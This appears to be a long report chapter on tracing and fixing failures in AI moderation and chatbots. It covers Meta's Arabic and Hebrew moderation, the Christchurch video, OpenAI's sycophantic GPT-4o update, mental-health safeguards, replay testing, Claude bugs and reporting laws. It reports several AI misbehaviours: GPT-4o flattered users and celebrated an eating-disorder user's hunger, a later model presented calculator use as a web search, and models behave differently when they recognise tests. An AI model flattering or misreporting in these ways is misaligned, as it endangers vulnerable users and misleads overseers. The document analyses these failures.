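The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) cites a former employee who said colleagues had noticed wrong images in a bank that Meta created after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. According to internal documents from the spring of 2024, Meta had no process for removing entries that later policy decisions had made harmless. Meta disputed this and said it was relatively easy to remove an item. Both could be true if entries are easy to delete but nobody is responsible for ordering their deletion. The former employee also said many staff were afraid to complain about the wrongful removal of pro-Palestinian posts, which would delay reports of such errors to anyone who could correct them.

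### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook for about 17 minutes. The broadcast did not trigger Facebook's classifiers. Rosen (2019), writing for Facebook in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, reported that the live broadcast had fewer than 200 views and that the first complaint came 12 minutes after it ended.

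Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, gave two reasons for the classifiers' failure. They need many thousands of examples of what they are meant to detect, and broadcasts of massacres are rare. A more sensitive system might also have flagged thousands of harmless video game broadcasts, and reviewers could have missed a real attack among them. Futurism's *Training Day* reports that another executive, Neil Potts, told British lawmakers the problem was the camera's position. The gunman wore it on his helmet, and Facebook had not seen a video of this type before. According to an internal review from June 2019, described in Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*, the broadcast had scored fairly low on the classifier for graphic violence, and Facebook's systems could detect violations only after five minutes of broadcasting.

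Facebook's rules for handling complaints were also at fault. The company prioritized complaints about videos that were still live. It prioritized complaints about broadcasts that had just ended only if the user had chosen suicide as the reason. The people who reported the Christchurch video had chosen other reasons.

Matching also missed many copies. Facebook removed the original video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared, so roughly one in five of the copies it caught had already reached the site. People had filmed the video from a television or computer screen, cut it differently, or edited it on purpose to defeat the software. Facebook found more than 800 visibly different versions. It also began matching the soundtrack, which often stayed the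 same when the picture changed. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that copies were still on Facebook a year later.

The classifier needed more examples than real attacks had supplied, so Facebook asked London's Metropolitan Police for help. Firearms officers filmed their training exercises from the shooter's point of view, using body cameras that Facebook provided. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Firearms Officers Film Training For Counter Terrorism Initiative* says the footage would also go to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, so that other technology companies could train on it. Competitors don't usually get access to the material a developer uses for a repair. Facebook also used military videos, footage from police in other countries, and recordings of recreational and simulated shootings.

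According to the internal review, the new system could flag a broadcast of a shooting in about 12 seconds instead of five minutes, if the result holds up in practice. But the figure comes from Facebook's own work, and Gizmodo gives no rate of false alarms, even though Rosen had identified them as one of the main difficulties. Officers in a training exercise also know that nobody will die, and people under real attack behave differently.

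Facebook's systems later failed to flag the killing of David Dorn, a retired police captain, when it appeared in a live broadcast in 2020, and a subsequent broadcast in which a man shot his girlfriend. These failures don't prove that the new training data was worthless, because footage filmed from the shooter's position may be of little use for recognising a killing that a bystander films. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarised in The Next Web's *Facebook wants you to believe its AI is working against hate speech* (2021), is stronger evidence against the data. It found that Facebook's AI still could not consistently identify videos of shootings filmed from the shooter's position.

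Facebook also made changes that did not depend on video recognition. Users could now report violence or terrorism in a live broadcast with one click. Someone who broke the most serious rules anywhere on the site could lose access to live broadcasting for 30 days. Previously, only violations during a broadcast had counted.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Oversight Board recommended an independent review of whether the company's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew, including its use of automation, was unbiased. Meta hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, to conduct it. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) presents the results.

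In both Arabic and Hebrew, BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed some content and left up other content that broke its rules. Wrongful removals were more common in Arabic, relative to the number of users, while more rule-breaking content stayed up in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers in the weeks before the fighting, when cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number. BSR found no intentional bias but several examples of unintentional bias.

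BSR could not calculate how much Meta should have removed, because nobody knew what share of posts in either language broke the rules. The data Meta gave it was also not reliable enough to publish. The size of the difference is therefore unknown. Its direction is well supported, because the data, individual cases and interviews all pointed the same way.

BSR's explanation for the Arabic errors shows how appeals and reviews can fail to correct a classifier. Spoken Arabic varies greatly by region, and Meta may not have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who knew the dialect. A Moroccan reviewer, for example, might misread a Palestinian idiom as praise for an armed group and remove the post. That decision then becomes a training label, and the classifier learns to remove other posts with the same idiom. If the appeals go to reviewers who don't know the dialect either, they will produce more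 wrong labels. BSR thought the training data probably did reproduce reviewers' errors in this way, and it listed less accurate classifiers for Palestinian Arabic as a possible cause that Meta should investigate.

*Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* cites an internal Facebook document that put the error rate of algorithms for detecting Arabic terrorist content at 77 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa. The figure is presumably a share of the posts the algorithms flagged, not of all Arabic posts. The document suggests that Meta knew of the weakness from its own measurements.

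An employee of an outsourcing company made one of the most conspicuous mistakes, which did not involve a classifier. While copying names from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, the employee added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a list of blocked terms. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam. As with the Colombian cartoon, one wrong entry affected a large number of posts. Meta now requires its own specialists to approve such additions and says it knows of no comparable error since.

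BSR made 21 recommendations. The table shows how Meta dealt with five that concern the accuracy of moderation.

| BSR's recommendation | Meta's final status | What Meta reported |
|---|---|---|
| Have working Hebrew classifiers | Complete | It had launched one for hostile speech, with no accuracy figure |
| Consider a classifier for specific Arabic dialects | Complete | It would add software that identifies the dialect |
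| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Complete | It launched a system in November 2024 and expected fewer errors |
| Assess accuracy in Arabic under the policy on dangerous organisations | Already in place | It had a continuous accuracy programme, with no figures |
| Track hate speech by the group it attacks | No further action | It lacked resources and had other priorities |

Meta (2022) announced that the company had launched a Hebrew classifier since the fighting, and Meta (2023) marked the recommendation as complete in September of that year. A few weeks later, after Hamas's attack of 7 October, the company acknowledged internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the system to work properly. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this, and The Intercept (2023) quotes the passage. A recommendation can therefore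 be marked complete even if the model is not used in a place where people post a great deal of abuse.

Meta also measured accuracy unevenly across languages. For many, including Arabic, experts re-examine a sample of decisions, and Meta scores how well those decisions follow its rules. The Guardian's documents show no such score for Hebrew. They describe scoring some decisions as "unfeasible", which the former employee attributed to a lack of Hebrew-speaking reviewers. Meta replied that it measures accuracy in Hebrew in several ways, including checks by Hebrew speakers. It has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier reduced the difference between the two languages. *Israel and Palestine*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, says that two years after the review Meta was still removing too much content about Palestine and too little hostile speech in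 Hebrew.

Meta (2024) also reported that it had added Hebrew-language moderators after the October attack and was sending Arabic posts to more suitable reviewers. The second change could also improve the classifiers by giving them better labels, though Meta does not claim that it has.

### What the Oversight Board can require

If the Board overturns the removal of a post, Meta has to restore it and consider whether it can do the same for identical posts in a similar context. The Board's recommendations about classifiers, banks or measurements are only advisory. Meta has to respond to them but may refuse, so the Board cannot require it to change a faulty model.

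The Board tries to make its advice testable, and in the cartoon case it set conditions for considering each recommendation implemented. For the recommendation on successful appeals, Meta had to tell the Board what rates trigger a review of a banked item and publicly confirm that such reviews were active for every bank that targets forbidden content. For the recommendation on delays, Meta had to set a target time and supply a year of data on its progress. These conditions are much better than a promise to improve, but Meta controls the data, and some of it goes only to the Board.

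Meta also controls what the Board may publish. After a long exercise to verify how many times its software had removed the Colombian cartoon, Meta barred the Board from disclosing the number, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The Board asked Meta 26 questions in that case, and Meta answered 24 in full. One of the two partial answers was about the accuracy and error rates of its banks.

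Meta refused outright to publish error rates for its banks under each policy. It argues that a figure for a bank alone would mislead people, because a bank is one stage in a longer process and a later stage may correct its mistakes. This argument has some merit, but the Colombian case weakens it, because the later stage, appeals, corrected 210 mistakes but did not fix their cause. Meta could also publish the bank's error rate beside the rate for the whole process.

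No comparable test applied to the BSR review, for which Meta reported its own progress. Meta (2025) counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, but its definition of "complete" includes partly implementing what it had committed to do, and it sometimes committed to less than BSR had asked for. Meta also says that its updates do not amount to accepting BSR's findings. Human Rights Watch describes the Board's policy guidance as also non-binding, but presents the review as partly a response to the Board's recommendation. Meta says it had begun planning the review before the Board made that recommendation, and then tried to take it into account.

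### What the Digital Services Act adds

In January 2021 the Oversight Board asked Facebook to tell people when software removed their posts, let them appeal to a human, and publish how often it reversed automated removals. The company replied that it was assessing the feasibility of each request. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires much of what the Board asked for, for users in the EU. It has applied to the largest platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, since August 2023.

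| Duty | What the platform has to do | How it can help to trace an error |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a removal | Name the rule and the facts, and say whether software found the post or made the decision | Separates mistakes by software from mistakes by reviewers |
| Appeals | Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and not decide them by software alone | Involves a person in checking the software's answer |
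| Outside disputes | Cooperate with certified bodies, whose decisions do not bind it | Provides an opinion from someone who does not work for the platform |
| Published error rates | Report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | Can reveal a model that is getting worse |
| Audits | Pay for an independent audit every year | Lets outsiders examine the company's claims |

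The largest platforms must publish their figures twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules, while the Board has no comparable power.

However, the Act gives companies a lot of freedom in how they calculate error rates. An easy method is to divide the number of automated removals a company later reversed by its total number of automated removals. But this leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, so a company could improve its figure by making appeals tedious. It also ignores posts that the software should have removed but didn't, such as the Christchurch broadcast. A random sample of the kind the Board proposed in 2021 would be better evidence.

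Under the language rule, Meta has to report accuracy for Maltese, which about half a million people speak, but not for Arabic or Hebrew, because neither is an official language of the EU. The law would therefore not have required Meta to publish the comparison that BSR lacked.

Appeals under the Act are useful only if the person deciding them has enough information. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the rules on appeals, because users apparently could not explain their case or supply evidence. Meta denied any breach. In the Colombian case, a sentence from the user about police violence might have helped the reviewer who mistook the cartoon for incitement. It would also have given engineers more information than a label of "allowed" or "forbidden".

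### Fewer automated removals and disputed account bans

In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that one or two of every ten removals in the previous month might have been mistakes. Meta would now focus its automated searches on illegal content and the most serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. It would wait for a user to report less serious violations before acting on them. It would also raise the confidence level its software had to reach before removing a post, and had begun to use large language models for a second opinion on some decisions.

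Meta later reported that moderation mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Bullying and violent content on Facebook increased slightly over the same period. Both changes are roughly what one would expect from raising a threshold, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis alerts. A classifier that removes less content will make fewer wrongful removals even if nobody has improved the model.

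Meta kept automation for the most serious offences, where a mistake does the most harm to the person accused. From the spring of 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had wrongly disabled their accounts, in some cases for child sexual exploitation. The BBC reported that Meta restored several accounts after its journalists asked about them. Meta acknowledged a technical error that had suspended some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts. The complaints alone cannot show whether there was one, because people whom Meta banned correctly may also claim to be innocent. The public does not know whether the mistaken bans came from a classifier, a wrong entry in a bank or a reviewer, each of which would need a different fix. In the restored cases, journalists' questions seem to have worked where the normal appeals had failed, as the Board's attention did for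 the breast cancer post.

In January 2026 the Board announced its first review of a permanently disabled account. Meta had referred the case, which concerned an Instagram user who had posted threats against a journalist. Meta had chosen to ban the user although the account had too few violations for an automatic ban, so the case does not test mistaken automated bans. The Board also still hears disputes about single posts. Meta's *Oversight Board* page lists a recent decision that Meta was wrong to leave up a reported AI-generated sexualised video.

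Meta announced in March 2026 that newer AI systems would take over more of its moderation during the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. People would still handle the most serious decisions, including appeals against account bans. The new systems may well be more accurate than tired reviewers working in a dialect they barely know, but Meta has trained and tested its classifiers on reviewers' decisions. If people review fewer posts, Meta will have fewer human decisions to compare with the software's, unless it pays people to check a regular sample of what the software decides.

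## OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers, whereas Meta trains its classifiers on the decisions of paid reviewers. OpenAI both builds and runs ChatGPT, so users' complaints go straight to the model's developer. In April 2025, the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It withdrew the version within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong, which together explain how users' reactions can change a model.

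Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg that is more serious than merely irritating flattery. A user pretending to have an eating disorder wrote about embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Someone who really was ill could have received the same answer.

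### The balance of rewards

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models) and whether users like it.

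The weight of each signal can determine which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If quality makes up 80 per cent of the reward and approval the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6, but at 60 per cent the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not give its weights, but a model can learn to flatter in this way without anyone intending it.

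The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats) and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

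This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. OpenAI did not describe testing it directly by retraining the model without the thumbs signal and checking whether the flattery disappeared.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

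Some expert testers who chatted with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users rather than ordinary users who get too much praise from a chatbot.

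OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, and later described this as the wrong call. The decision was understandable, because the A/B test had produced numbers, while the testers had only a vague impression that nobody had turned into an example engineers could measure.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this without knowing exactly what was wrong with the new version, whereas Waymo, which first had to find the fault, needed eight weeks to correct its cars' behaviour around school buses.

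In its May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let behaviour or personality problems block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It planned to offer some updates to volunteers first and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

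OpenAI published the results of a sycophancy test when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its promise to act on testers' unease is harder for outsiders to check, because they may never learn of a release that the company blocks for this reason.

### User feedback as both reward and warning

A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it. A person who asks whether to leave a secure job may like hearing that the idea is brave, and if they later regret leaving, they are unlikely to go back and change the rating. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

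OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to judge the A/B test. A model trained to win approval will probably do better on a test that measures approval, even if its answers have only become more pleasing. The evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model was also not independent enough of what the model had learned from, because the model used doctors' orders to predict an illness that the doctors had often already suspected.

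Users' reactions after the update's release helped reveal its sycophancy, and OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up. In a written complaint, users can describe a pattern across many answers or report a fault that no evaluation covers, which they can't do with a click. OpenAI also observed that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, so a developer could use thumbs-down ratings to choose which conversations to examine without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up.

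The risk of sycophancy was known before the update. Ezell and colleagues cite 2023 research on how people may encourage it by rewarding answers that are agreeable rather than correct.

### Sorting the causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the causes of incidents into three categories and give the GPT-4o update as an example of one of them, system factors. The table extends their scheme to the rest of the case.

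| Category | What it covers | Possible causes in the GPT-4o case |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | Ratings that favoured agreeable answers, and a new balance of rewards |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | A request for praise, or memories from earlier chats |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | Missing the danger in a message, or putting approval before the user's welfare |

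By "cognitive errors", Ezell and colleagues mean visible flaws in a model's behaviour, and they do not assume that it thinks like a person.

The timing suggests that a system factor was the main cause, since ChatGPT's users did not all change their behaviour on 25 April. Context helps to explain why the effect was worse for some people. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

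The third category helps in choosing a remedy. In the eating disorder example, the model may have failed to connect hunger and dizziness with illness, which would be an error of understanding that more training examples about eating disorders might correct. Or the model may have made the connection and still given the user what they asked for, which would be an error of decision-making and a reason to change the rewards. An engineer could get some idea of which error occurred by showing the withdrawn model the same message in a new chat and asking whether the writer seemed ill.

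To investigate the case properly, someone would need several records:

- the full conversations, with the time, the model version, the system prompt and anything the memory feature supplied
- a log of every change to the training data, the feedback and the learning methods
- the weights of the reward signals before and after the update
- the models that OpenAI trained to test each change separately
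- the results of the evaluations and the A/B test, with the testers' comments
- access to the withdrawn model, to run the conversations again under the same settings

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep conversation logs and change logs, and give investigators access to these logs and to the model. They also want records of any tools a model used, which would add little in an ordinary chat but are essential for understanding incidents with AI agents like those of 2026. A user typically has only the transcript. OpenAI has the rest and investigated itself, so the public received its conclusions without the evidence behind them.

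### ChatGPT and people in distress

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and other families sued later that year. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that version cannot have contributed. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful death case over a US teenager and said ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help. OpenAI also promised to improve how its models respond to signs of a mental health crisis.

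OpenAI first changed the system around the model. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 September, announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI was testing this switching by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) that the system decides message by message and switches models only temporarily. The original model stays the same, so switching helps only when the system recognises that a message is sensitive.

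OpenAI changed the model itself on 3 October. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work, which involved more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, and outside experts reviewed them. Clinicians also wrote ideal answers and graded more than 1,800 responses. The company then trained its default model, a version of GPT-5, to follow the guides.

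| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired answers in real use | Fall according to clinicians | Acceptable answers in automated test, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania or delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the GPT-5 version of 15 August. That makes the figures hard to compare directly, but the clinicians found noticeably smaller improvements. In the psychosis test, the automated grader found almost 90 per cent fewer bad answers. OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high automated score mainly shows that the model learned what was in the guides. The clinicians agreed on only 71 to 77 per cent of the answers they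 rated, so there may be no single standard that a model could meet every time.

All three measures indicate that the answers almost certainly improved, but none of them shows whether the people who received the answers were better off.

OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.15 per cent of users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025, that would be 750,000 and 350,000 people. Most of them presumably had these problems before they used ChatGPT, but even a small change in how the model answers would affect many people.

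### The distress tests in later system cards

OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains the first results. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. The company built the new tests around cases where its existing models had given poor answers, so they are effectively regression tests. Because they came after the failure, OpenAI could run them on the August model only retrospectively.

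OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025, although it reported that the model did slightly worse on the mental health test than the October model. The new model still did better than the August one. The release may have been reasonable because the decline was small and the test was deliberately hard, but it shows that a decline on a regression test does not necessarily stop a release.

OpenAI still used these tests in 2026, but in a different form. The original tests scored an answer to a fixed conversation. OpenAI's May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant describes tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which another model plays the user through an extended conversation. Each answer affects what the simulated user writes next, which is closer to how people confide in a chatbot.

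OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers self-harm in conversations where no single message reveals the user's intention. It also includes separate tests for users under 18 in six categories, including emotional reliance and self-harm, and Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because it keeps changing its policies, graders and data, so readers cannot use them to measure how much the models have improved since October 2025.

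There is less independent evidence. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi saw no improvement in that model's mental health results and objected that the tests check only whether an answer violates OpenAI's policy, so an answer can pass and still be of no use to a desperate person.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated four published tests of how models handle matters such as suicide risk and harmful requests, and also studied 20,000 real conversations. The paper points out that most such tests are small and simulated, and that nobody knows how closely they resemble what people write. Stamatis and three of her co-authors work for Slingshot AI, a mental health AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism is fair. A developer with millions of real conversations is in a much better position to address it.

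### Replaying real conversations before a release

OpenAI now tests new models on conversations that people had with older ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
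3. Search the answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade the answers for each known kind, and use the results to predict how often it will occur.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

The last step turns a safety test into a forecast that can be wrong. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at what had happened.

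| Measure | Result for replayed conversations |
|---|---|
| Correctly predicted a rise or fall, where the rate changed by at least half | 12 of 13 (existing tests on difficult prompts: 7 of 13) |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than the difficult prompts were | 6 of 9 |
| Closer than simply assuming no change | 11 of 20 |
| The same, where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 | 8 of 11 |

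The method is clearly better than the difficult prompts at predicting the direction of a large change. Its advantage over assuming that nothing will change is much weaker, and the researchers found no evidence of one when they averaged over all 20 categories. "No change" was a good guess because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of the previous model. But a developer mostly needs a warning about the rates that do change, and the replays did well on those.

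OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical prediction would be 15 or about 7. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, mainly because their test set-up did not match the real service closely enough.

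Comparing the old and new models' answers to a random sample of users' messages would probably have caught the sycophantic update if one of the graders had looked for flattery. The fault appeared in everyday chats, so the sample would have contained plenty of examples, and the old and new answers to the same message would have been easy to compare.

Failures with suicidal users are harder to find this way. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. It estimates that one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thinking, so if a model answered one in a hundred of those badly, the failures would be exactly at that limit. OpenAI still relies on targeted tests for rare but severe harms. The new model also writes only one answer in each replay, in a conversation that an older model has shaped. Replays could therefore miss the effects of a model that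 encourages a delusion a little more with every reply, because its conversations could develop in ways the old ones never did. Somewhat reassuringly, longer simulations did not make the predictions meaningfully better in OpenAI's early experiments.

Another problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, but replays largely solve this. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones.

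OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate rates of forbidden content for the GPT-5.5 system card, so the method is already part of its release checks. Outsiders can't repeat this because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free use of older models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough check by outsiders.

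### Claude's three infrastructure bugs

Answers can get worse without any change to the model. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained about the quality of its answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the systems that run Claude.

| Bug | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | Sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September |
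| Wrong server settings | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | From late August, with fixes from 4 September |

The routing bug affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 until a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of them, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

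New training data would not have helped with any of these bugs, yet someone who saw only the answers might well have blamed the model. Ezell and colleagues' scheme does not list servers or compilers among its system factors, though they say their list is incomplete and would let investigators add to it. To find these bugs, an investigator would need to know which machine produced each answer and what had recently changed on it.

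Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The complaints were confusing because each bug had different symptoms. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic's privacy controls also meant that engineers could not simply open the bad conversations and try to reproduce the fault. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company explained that these controls "limit how and when engineers can access user interactions with Claude", particularly if the user has not submitted them as feedback.

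Anthropic corrected the routing, withdrew the faulty settings and replaced the calculation that had exposed the compiler fault. It also promised more sensitive evaluations and began running quality tests continuously on the live service. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, who noted an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code) and thought Anthropic was relying too heavily on evaluations of the whole model.

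Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode seven months later. It traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the company's coding product, again without any fault in the underlying model. One change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from it. After the complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of tests and found a 3 per cent drop in performance on one of them. OpenAI could not separate the effects of its changes to GPT-4o as easily, because removing one would have meant training the model again. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made the repairs possible.

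### What a developer can see

OpenAI's replay tests and thumbs ratings both depend on ordinary people using ChatGPT, so they don't cover the use of products that other companies build on a model, such as the note-writing software in the hospital example.

| Use of the model | What the developer can examine |
|---|---|
| Consumer chats, where the user allows their use for improving models | Conversations and ratings, which OpenAI also uses for replays |
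| Consumer chats where the user has refused, and Temporary Chats | OpenAI leaves them out of its replays |
| Products that call the model through its API (its interface for other software) | Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI leaves this traffic out of its replays |
| Customers with a zero-retention agreement | Ordinarily nothing afterwards, unless the law requires storage |

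Williams and colleagues also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, and any conversation with an attached file. Their predictions therefore apply mainly to consumers typing into ChatGPT. A fault that appears mainly when a model summarises medical appointments could be common in hospitals yet missing from the sample.

These limits protect people's privacy. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more serious, and offer zero retention only to customers who meet strict conditions. In medicine these two ideas conflict, because a hospital's errors can be serious and its records are also among the most private.

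A developer without the logs depends on its customer to report the failure. ChatGPT users can submit feedback with a conversation ID, which lets OpenAI find the exact exchange. A nurse who spots a wrong instruction in a note can't do this unless the product maker has built a similar feature. Under a zero-retention agreement, the product maker would have to recreate the error with an invented patient and send the recreated exchange instead of the original.

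## Reporting laws for AI models and the 2026 agent incidents

If a product maker finds a fault in another company's model, no AI law in force in the EU, California or New York clearly requires it to tell the model's developer. These laws mostly require companies to report to a government. When a model developer learns of an incident through these laws, it is usually because the developer itself must report it.

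| Law | Who reports | To whom | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer | The provider (usually the product maker) first, then the authorities | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | National authority | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model developer | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
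| California's SB 53 | Model developer | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Model developer | The state | 72 hours | January 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The most detailed reporting rules in the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems, which include the safety components of some regulated products and software for choosing job applicants. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) and then the authorities. By comparison, American hospitals have ten working days to report a similar incident involving a medical device to its manufacturer.

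A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm, which Sidhu and colleagues set out:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

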